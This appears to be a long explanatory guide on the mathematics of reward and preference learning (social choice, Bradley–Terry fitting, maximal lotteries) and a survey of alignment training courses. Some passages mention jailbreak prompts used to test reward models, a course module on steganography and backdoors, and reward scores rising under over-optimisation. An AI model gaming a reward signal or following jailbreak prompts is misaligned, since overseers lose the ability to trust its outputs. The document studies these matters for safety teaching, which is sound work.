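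Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick a single winner from every combination of strict rankings. If at least three options can win and the rule is not a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Suppose three annotators rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. If everyone is honest, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If one of the two who prefer B submits B, C, A instead, A and B tie at 7, and if both do, B wins by 7 to 6.

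| Assumption | Does it hold for annotation? |
|---|---|
| At least three options (both theorems) | Yes |
| Any combination of rankings may occur (both) | Often, but some preferences have more structure |
| The result is a complete, transitive ranking (Arrow) | Yes for a reward model, but a policy doesn't need one |
| Pareto (Arrow) | Yes if each response has a free score and all pairs are compared equally often, but not always for a restricted reward model |
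| Independence (Arrow) | No |
| The rule picks one winner without using chance (Gibbard–Satterthwaite) | Only if the policy always gives the highest-scoring response |

Arrow's conclusion need not hold when annotators' preferences are structured. For example, if each annotator has an ideal answer length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length, the majority preferences of an odd number of annotators never form a cycle. Both theorems still apply when annotators label only a few pairs, as they usually do, instead of ranking every answer, because a fixed rule that uses only part of each ranking is still a rule on rankings.

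The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as stated does not cover policies that respond at random, but Gibbard extended it to such rules in 1977. If no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking, and the rule never chooses an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, then the rule must pick a voter at random and choose that voter's favorite option.

Whether manipulation matters in practice depends on who gives the feedback. Contractors who follow written instructions and supply a few labels among thousands have little reason to lie. Users who click a thumbs-up button may care about the result, and an organised group of them could influence it.

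### How a reward model can overrule everybody

In practice, a reward model can't score each response independently, because it has to score responses that no annotator has seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restriction can lead a rule to violate even the Pareto condition. In the paper's model, called linear social choice, a reward is a weighted sum of a response's known features, as in the linear model from the section on learning theory. Each annotator ranks responses by such a sum, using their own weights, and the rule has to return one set of weights for everyone.

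Ge and colleagues test aggregation rules against two main axioms. The first, Pareto optimality, is Arrow's condition. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to return the ranking formed by the majority preferences whenever such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. They proved that fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, violates both axioms on some datasets, even if every annotator ranks every response.

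In a small example with four responses, two-thirds of annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the remaining third give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Score for two-thirds | Score for one-third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

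Everyone prefers Z to Y, but the Bradley–Terry fit, with weights of 0.34 and 0.19, ranks Y above Z. The features of Y and Z are almost identical, so getting this pair wrong adds almost nothing to the loss. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and those comparisons determine the weights. The fit also violates majority consistency, because its ranking differs from the majority's ranking of W, X, Z, Y, which weights of 1 and 3 would produce.

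The error starts to matter when the model scores new responses. Everyone would also prefer an unseen response with features (−1, 0.5) to Y, but the reward model would score it 0.24 below Y.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a larger model does not guarantee Pareto optimality, which can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their proofs fix the model's size before choosing the dataset, so a larger model may still fix the problem on a given dataset. They also proved that linear rewards always satisfy Pareto optimality when the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, although majority consistency can fail even under these conditions. A team can easily rescale the lengths,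 but covering every direction may require new comparisons.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among the remaining responses that some set of weights can put there while respecting the earlier positions and every unanimous preference. Linear programming checks whether such weights exist. In the example, W, X, Z and Y have Copeland scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the rule returns the majority's ranking. It satisfies both axioms in general. Ge and colleagues proved that the unanimity check is essential, because no linear rule based only on which response wins each majority vote can guarantee Pareto optimality.

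To use the rule, a team must know, at least approximately, the majority's choice for every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Any weights that produce the right ranking satisfy the rule, but KL-regularised training depends on the gaps between scores. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and do not try to outperform existing methods.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead penalises a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On one set of real preferences, it reports 16 per cent fewer violations than with a linear Bradley–Terry fit. It also points out that the published proof of Ge and colleagues' theorem contains an incorrect weight vector, which can be corrected without changing the result.

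### Modelling the disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version, the distributions are normal, as in Thurstone's model, but each response has its own standard deviation.

This version can match the five annotators' win rates as closely as we like. It gives B and C almost no spread, sets B's mean slightly above C's, and sets A's mean above both by 0.25 of A's standard deviation. A cautious policy that compares the lowest 1 per cent of each distribution would choose B, despite A's higher mean.

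They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The model's input did not include which criterion applied. When they trained the normal-distribution version on each half separately, differences between responses accounted for 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores. This fell to 53 per cent on the combined data, so the method had detected the hidden context.

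They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of the prompts. A version that represents the distribution as a set of categories did so for 32 per cent, but for only 13 per cent when the researchers used the lowest 1 per cent of each distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. The researchers did not test policies trained on these reward models.

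Comparisons can't always determine the spread, just as they can't determine correlations (see the section on choice models). Caution also depends on a zero point, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose that leaving out the Pell Grant is worth 0 to every student and mentioning it is worth −1 to some. A policy based on the worst case then leaves it out. If we instead say that mentioning it is worth 0 to low-income students and leaving it out is worth −10, the policy mentions it, although no student's preferences have changed.

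### Separate models for groups

Another remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. The model for the three annotators who prefer A would score A higher, and the model for the other two would score B higher. If a user's group is known, a chatbot can give them the answer that group prefers. Otherwise, it can show both answers or choose between the models at random. Halpern and colleagues also describe methods that adapt a shared model to each user, and they warn that this may reinforce people's existing views. Group models don't help when the same decision must apply to everyone, such as whether a chatbot should answer questions about a dangerous chemical.

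The data must also make it possible to identify the groups. Suppose answers A and B each win half of their comparisons, and each annotator judges the pair once. Everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer A and half B. Asking each annotator again would distinguish these cases, since indifferent annotators would repeat their first choice only half the time. Halpern and colleagues cite two theoretical papers in which, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each type is. Recording annotator identities and collecting several labels from each person is therefore worthwhile, even if the first model will pool everyone's labels.

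### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A team can also avoid scores altogether by using a maximal lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. If you draw one option from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, a randomly chosen annotator is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so the five annotators would get A.

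In the section on choice models, the preferences formed a cycle in which A beat B 75 per cent of the time, B beat C 60 per cent of the time, and C beat A 55 per cent of the time. The winning margins are 50, 20 and 10 percentage points. In a three-option cycle, the lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 25 per cent, B gets 12.5 per cent and C gets 62.5 per cent. C gets the highest probability because only B beats it, and B loses heavily to A. The Bradley–Terry model ranked A first on the same data.

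Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then trains a policy against other versions of itself. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When both players use such a policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In practice, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, as in RLHF.

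Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that bounds this approach's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward a method achieves. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of each choice are η times the difference in reward. For large η, a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can do better. Bradley–Terry fitting without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about η, and the known upper bound grows like η².

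These are worst-case results about average reward, and they don't make the lottery fair to minorities. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the lottery would leave out the Pell Grant because 80 per cent of users prefer not to read about it.

| Method | Choice for the five annotators | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | B | None |
| Copeland | A | The majority's choice for each pair |
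| Distribution of scores | A by mean, B if cautious | A decision about how cautious to be |
| Group models | A for three, B for two | Annotator identities or repeated labels |
| Maximal lottery | A | A model of pairwise preferences instead of scores |

### Do axioms for elections carry over?

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice is well placed to deal with conflicting feedback because it already studies how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. They applied this argument to comparisons, to written principles for an AI system, and to the questions of who should give feedback and in what form.

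The case for social choice axioms is strongest when annotators disagree about values. If they disagree about whether a proof is correct, some of them are wrong, and a compromise between their answers has no special merit. Ge and colleagues similarly distinguish noisy judgements of a common truth, which suit maximum likelihood, from legitimate differences of opinion, which suit axioms.

Some axioms are also less compelling for annotation than for elections. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes unlikely with many annotators, so they apply Pareto optimality to a few principles instead, treating helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as three voters. They also doubt that majority consistency is desirable. If 51 per cent of annotators share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another, the axiom can require the reward model to adopt the majority's weights entirely, and to switch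 to the other set if two per cent of annotators change sides. Many teams would prefer a compromise between the two sets.

Halpern and colleagues identify two broader differences. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to generalise to new prompts, new responses and people who were never asked. Also, the policy is what matters in the end, and it may lack properties that the reward model has. Suppose everyone prefers X to Y, and the reward model correctly scores X one point higher. If the reference policy produces Y ten times as often as X and β = 1, the trained policy will still produce Y almost four times as often.

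## What existing training programmes teach

At least seven recent courses teach some of this mathematics, but none of the seven lists all six subjects. Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF comes closest with five, although it covers utility theory and social choice in only a few slides. Most teach Markov decision processes. The courses most often leave out social choice, followed by utility theory.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp of four or five weeks that teaches engineering skills. The Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in applied mathematics for alignment, has more mathematics and less coding than ARENA. Stanford's CS329H covers learning from preferences in general, while Lambert's course covers the training of language models after pretraining. Aadirupa Saha's *RLHF Theory for AI-Alignment and Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) covers the theory of learning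 from limited feedback. Reward learning is only one part of *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course at the Fields Institute in Toronto, and of *AI Alignment* (2026), a computer science course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

### What applicants need to know

ARENA looks for people who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. A few weeks before the programme starts, it sends participants about eight hours of reading and exercises on PyTorch, einops (a library for rearranging arrays of numbers) and some linear algebra. That is enough to refresh linear algebra but not to learn it. Applicants take a coding assessment and an interview, and the call for applicants doesn't mention a mathematics test.

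Iliad selects mainly for mathematical expertise, which its organisers expect most people to have from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) gives the criterion for its autumn courses as "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad also recommends some knowledge of deep learning, statistics and information theory.

The standard may be lower than this suggests. One prospective applicant had taken two calculus courses and a probability course, and had studied linear algebra and real analysis independently. An Iliad organiser told them this would probably have been enough for the April 2026 course, which had 40 applicants and 16 participants, but that the standard could change.

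Saha's course description lists the most demanding prerequisites. It requires concentration inequalities, stochastic processes and machine learning theory, and assumes familiarity with measure theory and basic functional analysis. But the same page includes a note to review basic probability and linear algebra, and the timetable includes lectures on concentration inequalities. A student without measure theory should probably ask the instructor before ruling out the course.

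Stanford requires prior study of machine learning, probability and statistics, linear algebra, calculus and Python. UMass has no formal prerequisites but strongly recommends a similar background, including graduate-level machine learning and some reinforcement learning. The Fields Institute also has no formal prerequisites, but its lectures draw on statistics, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic, so a student could enrol easily but struggle to follow them.

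Lambert's RLHF course assumes no knowledge of reinforcement learning. He designed it for students early in a master's or doctoral degree in AI (Lambert, 2026, *RLHF course student questions*). An optional refresher reviews language models, gradient descent, KL divergence, the logistic function and the definition of a Markov decision process. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* that the accompanying book suits someone who has finished a computer science degree.

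MATS, a ten-week research fellowship with mentors from AI companies and research groups, has no single list of mathematics to prepare. In its autumn 2026 call, MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. Each research track has a page describing its mentors and what they look for, so applicants can read those pages before deciding what to study.

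Some earlier advice on prerequisites was very different. RAISE, a project that has since closed, built an online course for people who wanted to enter AI safety research. Its 20 levels covered logic, set theory and computability, from truth tables to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. RAISE argued that formal semantics was worth studying because an AI built on a formal system would reason using proofs and models. The course contained no probability, calculus or linear algebra. RAISE's organisers acknowledged that the material was useful for agent foundations (the theory of idealised reasoning agents) but not for machine learning. They planned to add more subjects but never did.

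One abandoned course is weak evidence about a whole field, and its subjects are still taught. Iliad spends one day of its month of study on agent foundations, including Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. But every course above that names a mathematical background asks for probability.

### How much time reward learning gets

| Course | Teaching time | Part on reward and preference learning |
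|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Four weeks, plus an optional introductory week | One of five topics in the reinforcement learning week |
| Iliad | About 130 hours over 20 days | One day, or about 6.5 hours |
| Stanford | 18 sessions, or 24 hours | Almost all |
| Lambert | About 12 hours | Seven of the ten lectures after the refresher |
| Fields Institute | 30 hours, plus two weeks of project presentations | Part of one three-hour week |
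| Saha | 19 lectures, plus student presentations | Three lectures on learning from comparisons |
| UMass | 24 sessions, or 30 hours | Nine sessions, or about 11 hours |

The fraction of a course spent on reward learning can be misleading. Iliad's single day is only 5 per cent of the course, but it lasts as long as almost five Stanford sessions. The Fields Institute spends less time on reward learning than the table might suggest, because the same three hours also cover pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, feedback from AI systems and reinforcement learning for reasoning. If that week's seven topics got equal time, DPO would get about 25 minutes, enough for the derivation but not for exercises.

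ARENA's reinforcement learning week covers the fundamentals, a basic policy gradient method, PPO, RLHF together with training on verifiable rewards, and GRPO together with LoRA (a method for fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added parameters). If each topic takes a day, RLHF gets at most one day. Participants can return to it in the final week, when they do a project on any part of the course.

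At UMass, three of the nine sessions cover inverse reinforcement learning, and four cover RLHF, models of human preference and performance guarantees. The other two cover feedback from AI systems and reward learning from several kinds of signal. Of the seven courses, this one has the most even balance between demonstrations and comparisons.

### The six subjects

The table below uses five labels:

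- Required: students should know the subject before they start.
- Taught: the syllabus names the subject or one of its central results.
- Optional: students can choose a different activity instead.
- Not listed: the syllabus doesn't mention the subject, though the course may still teach it.
- Absent: the organisers' own description rules it out.

A course that teaches DPO counts as covering KL-regularised optimisation, because the DPO loss comes from solving that problem. Teaching RLHF alone is not enough, since a course can teach it as code without the derivation.

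| Course | Choice models | MDPs | KL-regularised optimisation | Learning theory | Utility theory | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Iliad | Taught | Taught; proofs optional | Not listed | Taught | Taught | Not listed |
| Stanford | Taught | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Not listed | Taught |
| Lambert | Taught | Taught | Taught | Not listed | Taught briefly | Taught briefly |
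| Fields Institute | Not listed | Taught | Taught | Taught | Taught | Not listed |
| Saha | In the description, not the timetable | Taught | In the description, not the timetable | Required and taught | Not listed | Not listed |
| UMass | Taught | Taught | Not listed | Taught | Not listed | Not listed |
| RAISE | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Stanford gives choice models far more time than any other subject. By topic, its 18 sessions divide as follows:

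- Nine cover choice models and how to estimate them: Bradley–Terry, random utility, factor models (which describe each person's tastes with a few numbers), maximum likelihood, Bayesian estimation, experimental design, active elicitation, style control and bounded rationality.
- Three cover assistance games and bandits.
- Two cover RLHF and DPO.
- Two cover social choice, including the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite.
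- Two are an introduction and a summary.

A bandit is a decision problem in which the learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. None of the session titles mentions Markov decision processes or inverse reinforcement learning, but those three sessions could reasonably be counted under Markov decision processes because bandits and assistance games are both close to them.

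Iliad covers much more than reward learning. The published materials for April 2026 contain these modules:

- Alignment: an introduction to the problem, alignment in practice, and reward learning theory.
- Learning: principles of learning, open questions about deep learning, singular learning theory, training dynamics, and data attribution.
- Representations: machine learning engineering, mechanistic interpretability, computational mechanics, and natural abstractions.
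- Agency: reinforcement learning, idealised agency, agent foundations, and world models.
- Safety guarantees: debate, steganography and backdoors, and worst-case interpretability.

The reward learning day begins with the assumptions behind the approach. Participants learn a theorem that RLHF leads to the right objective if people are Boltzmann-rational, then examine how real people differ from this model, for example when a task is too complex for them to judge. The day ends with assistance games, which Iliad describes as a controversial way to think about the whole alignment problem.

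On the reinforcement learning day, participants can either follow ARENA's first day on the subject and program agents in small grid worlds, or prove the Bellman equations and the convergence of two standard algorithms. The module on idealised agency covers the axioms under which preferences can be represented by a utility function, by expected utility, and by expected discounted reward, and what happens when some of these axioms fail. This is the fullest treatment of utility theory in any of the seven courses.

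Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* covers the same theorem much more quickly. On one slide, Lambert names the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and argues that RLHF satisfies essentially none of them, because preferences change over time, depend on how someone frames the question, and can be intransitive. Arrow's theorem gets one bullet point, which refers to "a few basic fairness criteria", but a student needs the exact conditions to see which one Bradley–Terry fitting violates.

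The rest of that lecture covers how companies collect preference data, which the more mathematical syllabuses rarely list. One common scale has five points and lets labellers choose a tie, while an early scale at Anthropic had eight points and no tie. The eight-point scale makes labellers favour one response even when they have no preference, so it affects whether the data can reveal incomplete preferences. Lambert also says that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that teams throw out much of the first batches while they decide what they want.

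Lambert estimates in Interconnects that about a quarter of his *RLHF Book* is on reinforcement learning. The book also has separate chapters on reward modelling, the nature of preferences, over-optimisation and regularisation.

Saha's timetable is mostly about bandits. An early topic is explore-then-commit, a strategy that tries each option m times and then always picks the one with the higher average. Suppose there are two options with rewards between 0 and 1, and their expected rewards differ by Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of committing to the worse one is at most exp(−mΔ²), so the expected regret over T rounds is at most

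mΔ + TΔ exp(−mΔ²)

The first term is the regret from trying the worse option m times, and the second is the expected regret from committing to it. With Δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000, the bound is 281 for m = 50, 35 for m = 150 and 200 for m = 1,000. It is larger at m = 50 because the learner may commit to the worse option, and at m = 1,000 because the learner keeps trying that option after the data have shown it to be worse. Deriving this bound is good preparation for the regret bounds in the section on learning theory.

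Three later lectures replace rewards with comparisons. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. The course measures regret against the Condorcet winner. For the five annotators in the section on social choice, an algorithm with low regret would therefore settle on A rather than B, which the Bradley–Terry model ranks first. This regret is undefined when majority preferences form a cycle.

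### What a missing entry means

A syllabus is only a summary, so a course may teach a subject as part of another topic without listing it. ARENA doesn't list KL divergence, for example, but the standard RLHF objective contains a KL penalty, so anyone who implements the full objective has to compute one. ARENA publishes its exercises, so a curriculum designer can check whether they include the derivation or only the code.

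Stanford recommends introductory courses in artificial intelligence and machine learning before CS329H. Students may well have learned about Markov decision processes there, which would make it reasonable for CS329H to leave them out.

The description of Saha's course includes preference modelling, noisy and biased feedback, and PPO with KL regularisation, but no dated lecture on the same page has RLHF or DPO in its title. The description is tentative, but students may still have met these subjects in the seven dated classes that include student presentations of research papers.

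Only RAISE clearly omits the mathematics used in reward and preference learning, because its organisers state that the course contains only logic, set theory and computability. The other programmes may teach topics they don't list, which readers can check by looking at the exercises or asking an instructor.

Graduates may not be able to use every subject a programme lists. At the Fields Institute, the grade depends on a final project, so a student could pass without using any utility theory. Stanford has three closed-book quizzes and two oral exams that can cover anything taught in class. UMass permits AI tools for everything except its in-class quizzes, so those quizzes are the best evidence of what a student can do alone.

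### What graduates could not yet do

Someone who learned only the listed subjects would have gaps. Five of the seven syllabuses omit social choice. A UMass graduate could infer a reward from demonstrations or comparisons, but might pool several people's labels without realising that this amounts to a Borda count, or that cleaning the labels first can change the voting rule. A graduate of Saha's course could prove that an algorithm finds the Condorcet winner, but might not realise that a reward model trained on the same people's preferences can favour a different option.

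Utility theory is missing from four syllabuses. Stanford's session on random utility models includes axioms, but a random utility model doesn't show which gambles a person would accept. A graduate could therefore mistake Bradley–Terry scores for utilities. If they had not studied Markov decision processes elsewhere, they might also add a reward bonus for progress that an agent could collect forever.

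ARENA, Stanford and Lambert don't list statistical learning theory. A graduate of Lambert's course could derive the Bradley–Terry and DPO losses but might not know how many held-out comparisons they need to measure a reward model's accuracy, or why a million more labels on common answers wouldn't correct the score of a rare one. Stanford students learn about Fisher information and can put error bars on fitted scores, but they would still need the argument about coverage to say anything about the policy trained on those scores.

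Mathematics departments are one source of the missing material. MAGIC, which offers shared graduate courses, has a module that covers concentration inequalities and metric entropy (the logarithm of a covering number) alongside alignment and deep reinforcement learning. *Announcement*, by Gergely and Kōshin, describes a shorter course that taught an initial part of mathematical alignment, beginning with classical learning theory, for four hours a week over six weeks. It was for people at the level of a university mathematics student, and applications have closed.

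The Fields Institute and ARENA don't list choice models. A Fields Institute student would know what a reward model is for, but would probably need more practice to test whether any set of scores fits the data. An ARENA graduate could implement PPO and GRPO, but might still apply the same minimum score to answers to every prompt, which the comparisons can't justify.

Iliad graduates probably have the opposite problem. They could explain what a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal about reward, but the course summary doesn't mention the solution to the KL-regularised objective. Graduates who haven't learned that solution might not be able to predict how halving β changes a policy, or notice a KL penalty coded with the wrong gradient. Deriving it requires much less mathematics than Iliad expects students to know on entry.

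## How much theory and how much engineering

ARENA teaches mostly engineering and Iliad mostly mathematics, and people who train alignment researchers disagree about which a beginner should learn first. Much of the disagreement is about whether people who start by running code soon find out when they are wrong. If they do, they can learn the mathematics as they need it, but if some mistakes never show up in the results, they need to know the relevant mathematics beforehand.

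### Learning by building

Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), argues for starting with projects in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He advises beginners to spend at most a month learning the bare minimum, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before trying anything longer. He argues that people learn faster when they see results quickly, and that projects help them find which gaps in their knowledge matter. He warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

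This approach still includes some mathematics. Nanda and Smith write that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need, but linear algebra comes first on their list, and they want readers to understand it deeply. According to a reader who commented on John Wentworth's *Study guide*, it recommends skipping prerequisites but taking linear algebra, probability and calculus. The reader objected that the order matters because advanced concepts build on earlier ones, and recommended a rigorous, measure-theoretic treatment of probability. Measure theory can wait for most work on language models, because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many responses, which makes an expectation over responses an ordinary sum.

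Nanda's advice may not fully apply to reward learning. He calls interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, partly because feedback comes quickly. In reward learning, the quickest feedback is often the reward model's score, which can be wrong. As the section on optimisation showed, weakening the KL penalty can keep raising the score after true quality starts to fall, so a beginner who watched only the score would think every change had helped.

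A good experimenter would measure true quality separately, as Gao and colleagues did with a second, larger reward model. Nanda also tells beginners to keep trying to disprove their own findings. But some errors don't change any of the usual measurements. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt only determine the differences between their scores, so a reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and perform just as well on any number of held-out comparisons. Someone who knows this would see, before running anything, that applying one cut-off score to all prompts is risky.

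### Foundations first

In describing a day on agent foundations, Iliad gives the main reason for starting with theory: "we must reason about the behavior of superintelligent agents before such systems exist". Once such a system exists, it may be too late to learn from mistakes. A weaker version of the argument applies to current reward models, because training can succeed by every measure the developers chose and still optimise the wrong objective. For example, a Bradley–Terry model trained on five annotators' rankings can favour one answer even though most of them prefer another.

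The obvious objection is that current reward models exist, so researchers can test them. Theory also has a poor record of predicting how neural networks behave. Iliad acknowledges in its course materials that deep learning has succeeded in ways that classical learning theory failed to predict, and in some cases contrary to its predictions. In another module, Iliad explains that worst-case proofs about a network's behaviour give vacuous bounds even for simple models. The requirement of 2.2 trillion comparisons in the section on learning theory is a bound of this kind.

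Mistakes in theory can also go unnoticed. Iliad's materials included the claim that any agent that reliably avoids exploitation must behave as if a utility function represented its preferences. But an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation too, as the section on utility theory explained. A reader objected to the claim, and another commenter agreed that the objection was true and important.

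These objections apply less to the mathematics that is most useful in reward learning. Generalisation bounds are meant to predict what a network will learn, and for large networks they are usually too loose to help. Results about identifiability, or the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, don't depend on a theory of deep learning, because they describe what the data and the objective determine, whichever network a team trains. They can still mislead someone who ignores their assumptions. A curriculum with little time for theory should start with results like these.

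Iliad's participants also spend a day on practical engineering skills such as writing training loops, renting processors and tracking experiments. A student who can derive the DPO loss but lacks these skills may train on the wrong tokens and blame the theory for the result.

### What employers look for

MATS's research on hiring suggests matching preparation to the job. MATS distinguishes Iterators, who run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, from Connectors, who create new research directions, and Amplifiers, who manage projects and help teams grow. In its 2024 report, MATS ranked Iterators as the greatest need of safety teams at the largest AI companies and of technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most needed Amplifiers.

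In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, though most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. The interviewees found several skills lacking, including the kind of machine learning bootcamps teach, the ability to work in large codebases, and coordination across teams. They also wanted research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS's report doesn't list mathematics among the gaps.

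This is some evidence for engineering, but a skills gap shows only which of the skills a job requires are scarce. Employers would have no reason to complain about mathematics if most applicants already knew enough of it. The report also describes itself as a synthesis of impressions, gives few counts, and covers AI safety as a whole. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

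The report does help someone decide what kind of engineering to learn. At the leading AI companies, research and production are separate jobs. Production engineers reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff, and according to MATS, people can't learn the work elsewhere. An outsider is usually better off preparing for research, which requires enough programming to run an experiment and enough mathematics to interpret the results.

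Someone who studies alone for a year may also end up understanding the field well but having nothing to show for it. Employers told MATS that they trust direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they know, more than credentials or publications. In the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the host says that in practice applicants to MATS need some tangible research output. A small theoretical result with a worked example could also count as output, although the MATS report doesn't cover how employers would judge one.

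### Outcome data from ARENA and Iliad

The most detailed outcome data come from ARENA 8.0, which ran in London in May and June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, and 26 people completed the programme. They rated their own skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last day. The table gives the average ratings for reinforcement learning. (A DQN agent uses a neural network to estimate Q-values.)

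| Self-rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning overall | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Understanding core concepts, such as MDPs and Bellman equations | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Building a DQN agent | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Implementing RLHF, given working PPO code | 4.6 | 8.5 |

On average, participants thought they would have needed 3.3 weeks to learn the reinforcement learning material equally well on their own, compared with one week on the course. This was the highest estimate for any of the four taught weeks, and the four estimates totalled 9.6 weeks.

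These numbers show that participants felt much more capable, which matters for people deciding whether to continue. But we can't tell from them how much participants learned, because ARENA published no test results and had no comparison group. None of the questions tested mathematics, so someone who rates their understanding of Bellman equations at 8 may be unable to solve one.

ARENA's results show how much self-ratings depend on a person's standards. Its most academically senior group so far, with 12 participants who held or were working towards doctorates, initially rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning, interpretability and evaluations than the previous group had. ARENA suggests that doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. At the end, most participants thought their initial ratings had been about right, but a significant minority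 thought theirs had been too low, which would exaggerate their gains.

The comments give mixed evidence about mathematics. About ten participants criticised the morning lectures, most often for moving too fast, particularly in reinforcement learning, while a similar number praised them. One participant praised the teaching assistants for "their patience to go over the math parts again and again". The new topics participants requested most often were work with coding agents, adversarial testing, and the oversight and control of AI systems. ARENA's list of suggestions doesn't include more mathematics, but people who wanted a mathematics course would probably have applied elsewhere.

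Job outcomes can't settle the question either. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before ARENA began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA.

Iliad has not published comparable numbers. After its April 2026 course, it reported that participants liked the course overall and would recommend it, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone found the choice of topics convincing. It also noted that students seemed to like exercises, coding and a variety of activities.

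Iliad could easily collect better evidence. Its students already choose between theory and coding for the day on reinforcement learning. If Iliad assigned these options at random and then gave everyone the same tasks, such as deriving a gradient and finding a bug, it could compare the two kinds of preparation directly. One group of 16 students would be too small. Split evenly, it would give the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for one day of teaching. Combining four groups would halve the detectable difference to 0.7. Iliad scheduled four courses between August and November 2026, so it could run a trial of this size within a few months.

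### Derivations and experiments in the field's record

DPO began as a derivation, and Tang and Munos used mathematics to find gradient errors in open-source libraries whose code ran normally. It also took a proof to show that pairwise comparisons can't determine how people's tastes for different options are correlated, because an experiment that failed to recover the correlations might have had too little data.

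With over-optimisation, experiment came before theory. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to measurements, and later work by Kwa and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues explained parts of the pattern. Experiment also came first with the simulated robot's backflip, since no theorem had guaranteed that so little human feedback would be enough. The same was true of the overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model. Statistics explains why correlated pairs cause overfitting, but OpenAI's team still had to find out by experiment how much it mattered for a real model.

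Theory and engineering often depend on each other. Randløv and Alstrøm reported their circling cyclist in 1998, a year before Ng and colleagues proved which reward bonuses are safe. For heavy-tailed errors, the proof came first, and Kwa and colleagues then looked for such errors in two reward models. The theorem gave them their main reason to examine the tails, and they needed the measurements to judge whether the danger was likely in practice.

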